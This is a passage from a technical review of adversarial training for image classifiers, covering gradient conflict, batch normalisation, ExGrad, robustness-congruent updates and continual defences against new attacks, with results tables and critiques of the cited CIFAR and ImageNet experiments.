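$$L = \alpha\,L(x', y) + \beta\,L(x, y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}(z, z'),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked version of the image $x$, and $z'$ and $z$ are their representations. Here γ is only the weight of the penalty. The two gradients they compared were those of the penalty and of the combined classification losses, so their results don't directly show whether the clean and adversarial losses conflict.

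The cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients stayed near zero, and more than 40% of the network's parameters were in conflict. This is weak evidence that the gradients oppose each other, because two unrelated gradients would also have a cosine near zero and about half of their entries in conflict.

Waseda and colleagues attribute the conflict to the part of the penalty that pulls the clean representation towards the attacked one. The penalty also pulls the attacked representation towards the clean one, which repairs the attack's damage. When they trained with only the pull on the clean representation, the conflict was strong. Their remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as a fixed target during each update, so only the attacked one moves.

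The stop-gradient reduced the conflict but did not reliably improve accuracy on its own. Waseda and colleagues found that batch normalisation also contributed to the problem. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the average of its inputs across a batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training it also keeps running averages of these statistics for later use.

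When clean and attacked images share a normalisation layer, the mean and standard deviation it uses may suit neither group. Suppose an internal signal averages 0 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an equal mixture, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. After normalisation, clean images average −0.89 and attacked ones 0.89, each with a standard deviation of only 0.45. Normalising the groups separately would give both an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

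Their second remedy uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images during training and shares all other weights. The finished network uses only the normalisation layers for attacked images, so it doesn't need to detect which inputs are attacked. The table shows each remedy alone and both together. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and WRN-34-10 is a larger, wider network.

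| Network and data | Remedy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Neither | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| | Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| | Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| | Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | Neither | 86.25% | 41.17% | 0.03 |
| | Stop-gradient | 86.60% | 42.04% | 0.31 |
| | Separate normalisation | 87.13% | 47.31% | 0.01 |
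| | Both | 88.27% | 47.98% | 0.23 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Neither | 60.23% | 19.66% | 0.00 |
| | Stop-gradient | 61.55% | 20.15% | 0.58 |
| | Separate normalisation | 62.41% | 22.45% | −0.03 |
| | Both | 67.04% | 22.25% | 0.40 |

In the first case, the stop-gradient raised the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but both accuracies fell. In the second, separate normalisation added six points of robust accuracy without reducing the conflict between them. The cosine is therefore a poor predictor of the network's final accuracy.

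Once the normalisation was separate, the stop-gradient did help, mostly by raising clean accuracy. The gain was about one point on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy hardly changed. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient needs separate normalisation because removing half of the penalty lets the clean and attacked representations drift further apart, so shared normalisation statistics fit them even worse.

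The complete method, AR-AT, also includes a small network that predicts the clean representation from the attacked one, which makes training more stable. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AR-AT reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. On the larger network, AR-AT had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (90.89% against 84.33%) but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (50.77% against 51.75%). With weights averaged over the course of training, it reached 90.06% and 54.03%, higher than TRADES on both.

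The normalisation layers are a small part of the network but have a large effect on its accuracy. When Waseda and colleagues switched a trained ResNet-18 to the normalisation layers that had processed clean images, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy against twenty-round PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. The shared weights evidently still supported much better classification of clean images than the robust network achieved. Some of the clean accuracy that seems lost in adversarial training may therefore be recoverable, although recovering it this way gives up the defence.

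Their results also suggest another reason distillation helps. The basic penalty worked better when clean and attacked images went through separate networks, which avoids both problems. Defences that distil from a separate network may benefit in the same way, whether or not they preserve old knowledge.

### Subtracting the clean gradient

CA-AT assumes that an update closer to the clean gradient is better. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how each gradient affects the network's resistance to attack, without making that assumption. It uses the margin on attacked images, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. A negative margin means the attack succeeded.

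ExGrad combines the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient and a gradient from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP is an existing defence that briefly changes the weights to make the loss on attacked images worse, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. For each batch, ExGrad works as follows:

1. Generate attacked images with PGD and compute the three gradients.
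2. Take a trial step along each gradient, a tenth of the usual size. Record how the margin of each attacked image changes, then restore the weights.
3. Use these changes to predict the margins for any mix of the three gradients, and find the mix with the best predicted margins. Small and negative margins count most.
4. Update the weights once with that mix.

The three coefficients may be negative, but they must add up to 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares may not exceed a chosen radius $R$. At the minimum $R$ of about 0.58, all three must equal 1/3, and a larger $R$ lets them differ more. The lowest possible clean coefficient is about −0.12 at $R = 0.8$, −0.33 at $R = 1.0$ and −0.53 at $R = 1.2$.

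At $R = 0.8$, the clean coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches during the first epoch, and the share quickly approached 100%. At $R = 1.0$, the average coefficients at the point of best PGD accuracy were −0.326 for the clean gradient, 0.601 for the adversarial gradient and 0.725 for AWP. That clean coefficient is almost the lowest that this radius allows, so the radius, rather than the measured margins, seems to have stopped it from falling further.

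This might look like evidence against any rule that protects the clean loss. But because the coefficients add up to 1, the update can also take the form

$$z = g_{\text{clean}} + \beta_{\text{adv}}\,(g_{\text{adv}} - g_{\text{clean}}) + \beta_{\text{awp}}\,(g_{\text{awp}} - g_{\text{clean}}).$$

The update starts from the whole clean gradient and adds the differences that the attacks make. A negative clean coefficient means only that $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ and $\beta_{\text{awp}}$ add up to more than 1, which exaggerates those differences. Even then, the update can keep a positive component along the clean gradient, because the adversarial and AWP gradients usually share a large component with it.

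Suppose the clean gradient is $(2, 2)$, the adversarial gradient $(3, 0)$ and the AWP gradient $(3, -1)$. Coefficients of −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 give the update $(3.2, -1.0)$. Its inner product with the clean gradient is 4.4, so a step of 0.1 still lowers the clean loss by 0.44 to first order, and GEM's constraint would not change the update.

Ye and colleagues measured the net component along the clean gradient as

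$$p_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\langle z, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2},$$

which is 0.55 in the example and has the same sign as the inner product in GEM's constraint. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-4, a moderately wide network. Accuracies are averages of three runs, and the last two columns cover the final 50 of 200 passes in one run.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Twenty-round PGD | AutoAttack | Average $p_{\text{clean}}$ | Batches with negative $p_{\text{clean}}$ |
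|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% | – | – |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% | – | – |
| ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% | 0.732 | 0.00% |
| ExGrad, $R = 1.0$ | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% | 0.270 | 0.92% |
| ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% | 0.145 | 22.28% |

At $R = 0.8$, the constraint would have corrected nothing in those final passes, even though the clean coefficient was almost always negative. ExGrad's clean accuracy was about one point higher than AWP's at this radius. The 0.18-point difference under AutoAttack is smaller than the variation between runs.

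These figures also suggest that clean and adversarial gradients did not usually conflict in the strict sense. At $R = 1.0$, the clean gradient contributed about −0.33 to $p_{\text{clean}}$, but the average $p_{\text{clean}}$ was still 0.27, so the adversarial and AWP gradients must together have contributed about 0.6. Both had positive coefficients, so on average they pointed partly along the clean gradient. Conflict may still have occurred in individual batches.

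The constraint would have mattered at $R = 1.2$, where over a fifth of late updates raised the clean loss to first order. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack were lowest at that value. Correcting those updates might have helped, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

Larger radii raised accuracy against PGD but lowered it against AutoAttack. ExGrad selects its mix using PGD images, so it may be adapting the network to that attack in particular. Ye and colleagues also saved each network when its PGD accuracy on the test images was highest, which makes the PGD figures somewhat optimistic for every method.

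They tested the effect of subtraction by fixing the clean coefficient and letting the other two vary. Lowering the clean coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 raised PGD accuracy from 55.53% to 57.40% and cut clean accuracy from 84.91% to 81.17%. Crossing zero made no special difference, since both accuracies were already moving in those directions. Subtraction here trades clean accuracy for robustness against PGD, much as changing the weights in an ordinary loss would.

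On CIFAR-100, ExGrad improved on AWP in both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. At $R = 0.8$, it reached 57.80% and 27.53%, compared with 53.96% and 25.78% for AWP. The cause of these gains is less clear, because the experiments that isolated the clean coefficient used only CIFAR-10. Each epoch took 1.45 times as long as with AWP.

### Hardening a network that already works

All the networks in these experiments except the transformers with adapters started from random weights. Those networks' clean accuracy therefore measures how well a method balances two goals learned together, but not how much an existing classifier would forget.

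The gradients would probably behave differently in a deployed model. Early in training from scratch, the network is bad at classifying both clean and attacked images, so much of what it learns helps with both. A deployed classifier already has a low clean loss and a clean gradient close to zero, while its loss on attacked images is very high. The shared component that kept $p_{\text{clean}}$ positive in ExGrad may therefore be much smaller or missing. Xue and colleagues' measure μ could also be misleading, because a tiny clean gradient makes it small even when the two gradients point in opposite directions.

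A near-zero clean gradient is a particular problem for CA-AT because its formula depends on that gradient's direction but not its length. In the two-weight example, shrinking the clean gradient from $(2, 2)$ to $(0.02, 0.02)$ leaves the update unchanged at $(5.83, 0.83)$. A-GEM's correction doesn't depend on the length either, but it adds a vector of length 0.7 to the hardening gradient, while CA-AT adds one of length 5.4. If the direction of a tiny gradient is mostly noise from the choice of batch, that noise would dominate CA-AT's update.

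The normalisation result suggests a quick test for deployed classifiers. A developer could restore the original normalisation layers in the hardened network and measure clean accuracy again. A large recovery would suggest that the accuracy loss came from changed normalisation rather than damage to the other weights. The test works only for networks with batch normalisation. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which treats each input separately and so cannot mix clean and attacked statistics. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether a similar split would help transformers, and Xue and colleagues list gradient conflict in the adversarial training of language models as an open question.

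In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani come closer to the deployed case by examining each layer as a network moves from ordinary to adversarial training. They found that updating some layers while preserving others substantially improved what the network could learn, and they use gradients to decide which weights to keep.

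## Updating a deployed classifier to resist more attacks

Developers usually have to update a hardened classifier again, because a better defence appears or someone publishes a new attack. Users notice when the updated model misclassifies an image that the old one got right, but average clean and robust accuracy can hide these errors.

### New errors behind a better average

A negative flip is an input that the old model classifies correctly and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose an old model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and the new model corrects 50 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 85% to 87%, so forgetting, measured as accuracy before minus accuracy after, is −2 points. The negative flip rate, which counts the new errors that users see, is 3%.

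Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues extended the idea to attacks in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. A robustness negative flip is an image for which an attack finds no damaging change against the old model but finds one against the new model. The test runs a fresh attack on each model, so the damaging change may be one that nobody tried before the update. The measured rate of flips also depends on the quality of the attack, because an image that was already vulnerable can count as a flip if the attack misses the weakness in the old model.

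One study compared seven defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 2,000 test images, using AutoPGD with an ε of 8. Whenever a more robust model replaced a less robust one, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the images became newly vulnerable. In the worst case, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, a net gain of 18 images, because 144 images became resistant and 126 lost their protection.

Different groups trained these models, and the new model did not start from the old model's weights, so the flips are not forgetting. Even two training runs of the same design would disagree on some images. The flips still matter to users, and fine-tuning the new model before release might reduce them.

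### Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training

An earlier method, positive-congruent training (PCT), fine-tunes the new model on unaltered images and adds a distillation penalty, weighted more heavily on images the old model classified correctly. Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training (RCAT) does something similar on attacked images, but with two teachers instead of one. They are the old model, which users already have, and the source model, a newer and more robust network that also provides the starting weights.

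For each training image with label $y$, the training program generates an attacked version $x'$ and computes

$$\gamma\, L(y, f(x')) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x'), f_{\text{src}}(x')\big) + \beta\, \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{old}} \text{ is right on } x'\big]\, D\big(f(x'), f_{\text{old}}(x')\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network in training, and $D$ is half the squared distance between two sets of logits, the class scores a network produces before converting them into probabilities. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. The first term is the ordinary adversarial loss. The second keeps the network close to the source model everywhere, which protects the newer defence. The third pulls it towards the old model, but only where the old model classifies the attacked image correctly.

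Suppose the old model gives an attacked cat picture a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", while the source model gives it 1 and 2 and gets it wrong. The sum of the two distance terms is smallest at a weighted average of the two models' scores. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, that average is 1.89 for "cat" and 1.56 for "dog", which removes the flip. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.2, it is 1.42 and 1.79, so the source model's error remains unless the adversarial loss corrects it. That loss has little influence because its weight, γ, was at most 0.1 in all four settings that Angioni and colleagues tried.

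RCAT uses a penalty to constrain the model's outputs rather than its gradients. GEM would correct any step that, to first order, raised the loss on reference data, whereas RCAT allows such a step if the other two terms in its objective fall by more. RCAT also has to keep the old model and run it throughout training, while GEM needs only stored examples. But RCAT lets the old and new models have completely different designs, which a method that protects particular weights could not do.

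The third term is less strict than the definition of a robustness flip. The program generates $x'$ against the network in training and checks only whether the old model classifies $x'$ correctly. A different change within the limit might still make the old model misclassify the image, so the penalty also covers some images on which the old model was never robust.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

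Angioni and colleagues prove that limiting flips does not stop a model from learning as it sees more data. The theorem concerns a problem with an explicit limit:

$$\min_{f}\ \hat{L}(f, \mathcal{D}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{L}(f, \mathcal{D}_0) \le \hat{\epsilon}.$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the part of it that the old model handles correctly, and $\hat{L}$ is the average error. For robustness flips, $\mathcal{D}_0$ contains the images on which no allowed change fools the old model, and an image counts as an error if any allowed change fools the new one.

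As the training set grows, the solution's error on new data approaches that of the best model that respects the limit, and its error on inputs the old model got right approaches the permitted level. Statisticians call this property consistency. The upper bounds on these gaps shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as they do without the limit, so halving them takes four times as much data.

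The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs.
- The old model did not learn from those examples.
- Training finds the exact minimum.
- For every model in the family under consideration, training error and true error differ by at most some amount $B$, which shrinks as data accumulate. The solution's error is then at most $2B$ above the best possible.

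With as little data as CIFAR-10 contains, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy about 49 points lower on test images than on training images. $B$ must be at least that large for such networks, so the guarantee allows a model to be 98 points worse than the best one. The experiments also break the proof's independence assumption, because the old models had trained on the same CIFAR-10 images that the updates used, although Angioni and colleagues say that a more complicated proof could do without this assumption.

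RCAT also differs from the theorem in using a penalty of fixed weight instead of an explicit limit. Angioni and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, which is safe for convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, but training a neural network is not convex. Choosing β does not guarantee any particular flip rate.

### Flip rates after an update

For the main test, Angioni and colleagues chose ten updates in which the new model had higher clean and robust accuracy but at least 3% of images became newly vulnerable. They compared plain replacement with 12 passes of fine-tuning using PCT, RCAT, or PCAT, a version of PCT that trains on attacked images and uses only the old model as teacher. The table shows their results averaged over the ten updates.

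| Method | Clean accuracy | Negative flips | Robust accuracy | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 87.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% | 4.9% |
| PCT | 92.6% | 1.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| PCAT | 90.5% | 1.7% | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 89.6% | 1.9% | 60.5% | 4.7% |

PCT destroyed much of the defence. In the worst update, the new model's robust accuracy fell from 59.35% to 15.95%, while its clean accuracy rose from 87.11% to 94.65%. This loss of the defence is forgetting in the strict sense. A network can also lose a defence when it learns new classes, but here the classes and photographs stayed the same. Distillation did not help because PCT compared the models only on unaltered images.

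RCAT kept the defence, but its effect on robustness flips is too small to be convincing. They fell by an average of 0.18 points, or about four images in 2,000, while the standard deviation for a single update is about 0.5 points. They increased in three of the ten updates. Ordinary negative flips fell by one point, which is a much clearer effect, though some of that probably follows from higher clean accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors overall tends to make fewer new ones.

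The old model's contribution is also uncertain. Every RCAT setting gave the old model some weight, so the experiments did not test fine-tuning with the source model alone.

The evidence from ImageNet is better. Over four updates, RCAT reduced negative flips by 0.55 points and robustness flips by 0.66 on average, and robustness flips fell in every update. Robust accuracy rose by 1.61 points. However, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 36,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which developers normally reserve for testing. The models had probably not trained on these images before, so the new data may explain part of the gain.

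They also applied the four ImageNet updates in a row, using each updated model as the old model for the next update. RCAT kept both kinds of flip at roughly 2% per update, while PCT's robustness flips reached 27% in the last update. These rates compare each model only with its immediate predecessor, so a user who skipped from the first model to the last could see a higher rate of new errors than in any single update.

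### Adding defences one attack at a time

RCAT assumes that a better model already exists and that the attack stays the same. A developer who learns of a new attack may instead have to fine-tune the current model on it. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, measured how training a network on one attack after another affects its earlier defences. They also treated unaltered images as a task, so some of their training sequences resemble hardening an ordinary classifier.

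Their remedy is Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR). The table shows a wide network's final accuracies on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on the first task in each sequence before the slash and accuracy on the second after it.

| Training sequence | Plain training | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, then PGD | 71.09% / 45.52% | 75.53% / 45.14% | 72.58% / 44.86% |
| PGD, then clean images | 15.19% / 83.59% | 41.21% / 77.02% | 44.86% / 72.58% |
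| PGD, then FGSM | 17.14% / 60.24% | 43.00% / 52.26% | 42.56% / 49.81% |

The first row is closest to hardening a deployed classifier. Plain training on PGD examples left 71.09% clean accuracy, and joint training on clean and attacked images left only 1.5 points more. Measured against joint training, forgetting accounts for little of the loss. With FGSM as the second task, clean accuracy was 70.60% after plain training and 86.10% after joint training, a much larger gap. FGSM, the weaker attack, may conflict less with clean accuracy, which would let a good method preserve more of it.

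These joint training results are a doubtful baseline, though. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples alone, and its clean accuracy was almost 15 points higher than Zhou and Hua's joint training reached with clean images included. When AIR beats joint training here, it is most likely because the joint training was poor.

Catastrophic overfitting could also have caused the collapse in the third row. After training on FGSM, the network resisted FGSM much better than PGD, which is the pattern this failure produces, even in networks with no earlier PGD training to forget. In Zhou and Hua's MNIST test, the same training sequence left 96.96% accuracy against FGSM and 2.56% against PGD. Learning to resist an ineffective attack could have produced that result without interference between tasks.

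Training in that order has little practical use, since a network that resists PGD usually resists FGSM at least as well. The more realistic case is updating the network to resist a new kind of attack.

### How AIR replaces old data

AIR stores no old images. It keeps a frozen copy of the network from before the update and uses altered versions of the new attacked images to recall what that copy would have done:

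1. Generate images with the new attack and train on them as usual.
2. Add random noise to the attacked images, then rotate, crop, flip or partly erase them. This breaks up the attack's pattern but leaves the subject recognisable. Zhou and Hua call it isotropic replay.
3. Blend random pairs of attacked images, with between 30% and 70% of the weight on each. They call this anisotropic replay.
4. Penalise differences between the outputs of the current network and the frozen copy on the images from steps 2 and 3.
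5. Penalise differences between the current network's own outputs on an attacked image and on its noisy version.

For the blended images, the program runs the frozen copy on the blend itself and uses that output. Zhou and Hua also tried blending the copy's outputs on the two original images, but training sometimes collapsed. They suggest that the copy's labels were already inaccurate and that mixing them compounded the errors.

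AIR is therefore a form of distillation similar to Learning without Forgetting, but with more varied inputs. It suits this problem because old and new attacks alter the same photographs. An image altered by a new attack is still close to the original, so it can stand in for the old data, which a picture from an unrelated task could not do.

In tests of the PGD-to-FGSM sequence, each part of AIR improved accuracy on the earlier attack but reduced it somewhat on the newer one. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy after PGD hardening was 47.88% with AIR and 40.58% without it, and accuracy against PGD was 21.41% with AIR and 17.31% without it. But Zhou and Hua tested only with FGSM and PGD. They said they left out AutoAttack because developers use it for evaluation and not for training, but that doesn't justify omitting it from the final evaluation.

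### Regularized Continual Robust Training

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied attacks that differ much more from one another. In their scenario, an organisation deploys a classifier trained against the attacks it knows. A research group later publishes an attack that defeats the classifier, and the organisation must repair the classifier quickly without losing its earlier defences.

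The scenario sets a loose limit on the loss during a grace period after each discovery, when the classifier may do fairly badly against the new attack, and a stricter limit afterward. The loss on each image is the loss under the worst attack known so far. The matching accuracy, called union accuracy, counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands every known attack on it.

#### A bound on the gap between attacks

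The method rests on a bound for the difference between the losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ under two attacks. For each image, measure the greatest distance that each attack can move the logits from their clean values. Let $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ be the averages of these distances over a sample of images. With high probability,

$$L_1 - L_2 \le M\,(\bar d_1 + \bar d_2) + D.$$

$M$ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows.

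If one attack can move the logits by at most 3 units from their clean values and the other by at most 2, then by the triangle inequality the logits under the two attacks are at most 5 units apart. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $M$ is about 1.41, and multiplying it by 5 shows that the losses differ by at most about 7.1. That limit rules out almost nothing, since assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. If training cut the distances to 0.3 and 0.2, the limit would be about 0.7, and a network that resisted one attack would have to resist the other almost as well.

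The bound limits the difference in loss between attacks, not the loss itself. A network that gave every image the same logits would have no gap but would be useless. A related result bounds the gap between clean loss and the loss under both attacks, but a network could close that gap by doing worse on clean images. The bound also doesn't apply directly to accuracy, because counting errors gives a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no finite $M$.

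#### The regulariser and its results

The regulariser, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), takes the average distance $\bar d$ for the attack used in training and adds it to the adversarial loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\bar d.$$

ALR resembles TRADES but compares logits instead of probabilities. To save time, the training program estimates the largest distance between them with a single attack step. The formula does not use the old model, so ALR is not distillation. It preserves earlier defences indirectly, by making the network less sensitive to changes of any kind.

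Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against four attacks in turn. The first limits the overall size of the change to the image, the second slightly distorts the image's geometry, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth shifts colours. Training on the first attack took 100 passes through the data, and each later update took ten. In the table, each update used only the newest attack, and union accuracy covers the attacks known at that point.

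| Stage | ALR | Clean | Overall-size attack | Geometric attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defence | No | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 69.70% |
| | Yes | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 69.84% |
| After the geometric attack | No | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 41.05% |
| | Yes | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 55.04% |
| After the per-pixel attack | No | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 7.95% |
| | Yes | 88.74% | 69.15% | 47.33% | 36.66% |
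| After the colour attack | No | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 2.49% |
| | Yes | 90.45% | 61.58% | 25.77% | 19.20% |

ALR made the first defence resist a geometric attack that it had not yet trained on, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. It then greatly reduced the loss of earlier defences, although the geometric defence still fell from 61.50% to 25.77% over the next two updates.

Without ALR, clean accuracy fell by ten points when the network learned the geometric defence and had almost fully recovered by the time the network lost that defence. The network did not train on unaltered images at any stage, so it cannot simply have relearned them. The drop looks more like a conflict between clean accuracy and resistance to geometric changes than a permanent loss of knowledge.

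Resistance to the overall-size attack also recovered from 45.45% to 70.53% when the network trained on the per-pixel attack. The two attacks are closely related, so training on one can evidently restore a defence against the other. The order of the attacks therefore affects how much forgetting a developer sees at the end.

#### Replaying earlier attacks

A developer who still has the training images does not need to store old adversarial examples, because the old attack programs can generate new ones. Dai and colleagues tested this form of replay by choosing one known attack for each batch, with harder attacks chosen more often. The next table gives the results after all four attacks. The last row is for a network trained from random weights on the worst of the four attacks for each image, which serves as joint training.

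| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Time for last update | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41% | 2.49% | 3.1 hours | 16.1 hours |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 90.45% | 19.20% | 4.2 hours | 27.9 hours |
| Replay | 86.64% | 29.44% | 2.3 hours | 15.7 hours |
| Replay with ALR | 87.62% | 34.92% | 3.4 hours | 26.9 hours |
| Worst known attack for each image | 83.64% | 36.02% | 8.5 hours | 26.8 hours |
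| New network, worst of all four attacks | 84.30% | 37.44% | – | 61.1 hours |

Replay alone added 27 points of union accuracy, while the regulariser, ALR, added 17 alone. Adding ALR to replay gained another 5.5 points and slightly raised clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image protected the classifier slightly better than replay with ALR, but it lowered clean accuracy by four points and made the last update take two and a half times as long.

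The new network, trained jointly from scratch, had the best union accuracy, 2.5 points above sequential training with replay and ALR. On CIFAR-10, sequential training had the better average over the four attacks, at 58.85% against 54.18%, but training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

How much time fine-tuning saves depends on which network trained from scratch it is compared with. Another such network, trained on one randomly chosen attack per batch, took only 13.2 hours and reached 86.32% clean and 30.76% union accuracy. Fine-tuning is still faster for a classifier already in use, which needs only the last update, and that took 3.4 hours.

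Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the attack in the regulariser with random noise, which takes less computation. Noise improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks during the first stage, but it often lowered union accuracy during fine-tuning.

The effect on an undefended classifier is unknown because every sequence began with adversarial training from random weights. The starting clean accuracy of 91.17% therefore already reflects any accuracy lost to the first defence.

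### Leaving the original weights alone

Some methods avoid changing the weights that earlier defences depend on. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, argue that AIR may fail when attacks differ greatly, because a single set of weights has to serve all of them. Their system freezes a large pre-trained image model and adds small trainable modules, and a separate component chooses a mix of modules for each image. After five attacks on ImageNet, it had 70.34% clean accuracy, against 49.33% for a baseline that trained on the attacks in sequence without these additions. The robustness results are less believable, because accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (68.49%) than under PGD (67.38%), although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. The attacks may not have worked properly against the component that chooses the modules.

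*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the whole original classifier and training a separate defence model on attacked images. A small third network weights the two models' logits for each input. For every later attack, the defence model learns from only ten examples per class. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the combined system had a clean accuracy of 0.881, compared with 0.898 for the original classifier alone, and an accuracy of at least 0.819 against each of nine attacks. The original classifier is essential for high clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.958 with both models and 0.559 with the defence model alone. The attacker in these tests knew the original classifier's design and training data but was unaware of the defence. An attacker who knew about the third network could try to make it treat an attacked image as clean, so these figures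 are not comparable with results from attacks that use the defended model's own gradients.

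## Keeping a defence while a model learns new tasks

In the updates described so far, the attack changed but the classes stayed the same. A classifier may also have to learn new classes after release. It can then lose both its accuracy on the old classes and its resistance to attacks on them.

### Replay combined with adversarial training

Mi, Tang and colleagues measured both losses in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (ICCV 2025). They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained a ResNet-18 on them in turn, while replaying a small store of old images. In the runs with adversarial training, the network trained on attacked versions of both new and stored images. The table shows final accuracy when the network must choose among all ten classes. Robust accuracy is measured against twenty-round PGD with ε = 8, and forgetting is the drop in clean accuracy,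 in percentage points.

| Training | Stored images | Clean accuracy | Forgetting | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 200 | 48.80% | 60.00 | 0.27% |
| Replay with adversarial training | 200 | 28.18% | 80.58 | 17.86% |
| Replay | 5,120 | 83.34% | 15.35 | 0.08% |
| Replay with adversarial training | 5,120 | 61.88% | 37.72 | 27.28% |
| Joint training | All | 91.81% | – | 0.00% |
| Joint adversarial training | All | 79.33% | – | 50.93% |

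A network that recognises only the last two classes can score at most 20%, so 28.18% is close to complete forgetting. But forgetting explains only part of the difference between 48.80% and 28.18%. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points in joint training, where nothing can be forgotten. With replay, it lowered clean accuracy by 20.6 points with 200 stored images and by 21.5 with 5,120. Learning the classes in sequence therefore added eight or nine points to the usual loss.

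Most of the errors came from confusing one task with another; the network could still distinguish the two classes within an old pair. When it was given the pair of classes an image belonged to, replay with adversarial training reached 84.49% clean and 44.30% robust accuracy, even with only 200 stored images.

### Why attacked images speed up forgetting

Mi and colleagues trace the extra forgetting to the gradients of attacked images. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a wrong class's logit equals the probability $p_i$ that the network gives that class:

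$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = p_i \quad \text{for every wrong class } i.$$

Each training step therefore lowers the logits of the wrong classes, most strongly those with the highest probability. Suppose "cat" is an old class, while "truck" and "ship" are new. For a picture of a truck, the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "ship" 0.1. An attack changes these to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so training pushes the cat logit down three times as hard. Because all classes share most of the network's weights, the update can also lower the cat logit on pictures of cats, and only a few stored cat images counteract this.

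As evidence, they found that attacked images produced larger gradients than clean ones during training. This supports only part of the explanation, because the length of a gradient does not measure how much of it affects the old classes. An attack on the truck picture could also raise the probability of "ship", a new class.

In the 2023 version of the paper, adversarial training on only the stored images reduced forgetting of clean images, while adversarial training on all images increased it. This result fits the explanation better. An attack on a stored image of a cat raises the probability of other classes, including the new ones, so training on the attacked image lowers the logits of those classes and protects the old class.

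Replay also defended the network less well than joint training, reaching at most 27.28% robust accuracy compared with 50.93%. Mi and colleagues suggest that the network overfits the few stored images, which biases the direction of the attacks generated during training. They compared the gradients used for these attacks with those of a jointly trained network and found that they were more similar when more images were stored. Two separately trained networks would differ somewhat anyway, so low similarity alone is weak evidence of bias.

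### Adjusting logits and choosing stored images

The first part of their remedy changes the logits before the training program computes the loss. From the logit of each class $i$ it subtracts

$$v_i = -\ln\frac{n_i}{N} - \alpha_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training images of that class, $N$ is the total and $\alpha_i$ is a tuned constant. Old classes have few images, so they get a larger subtraction.

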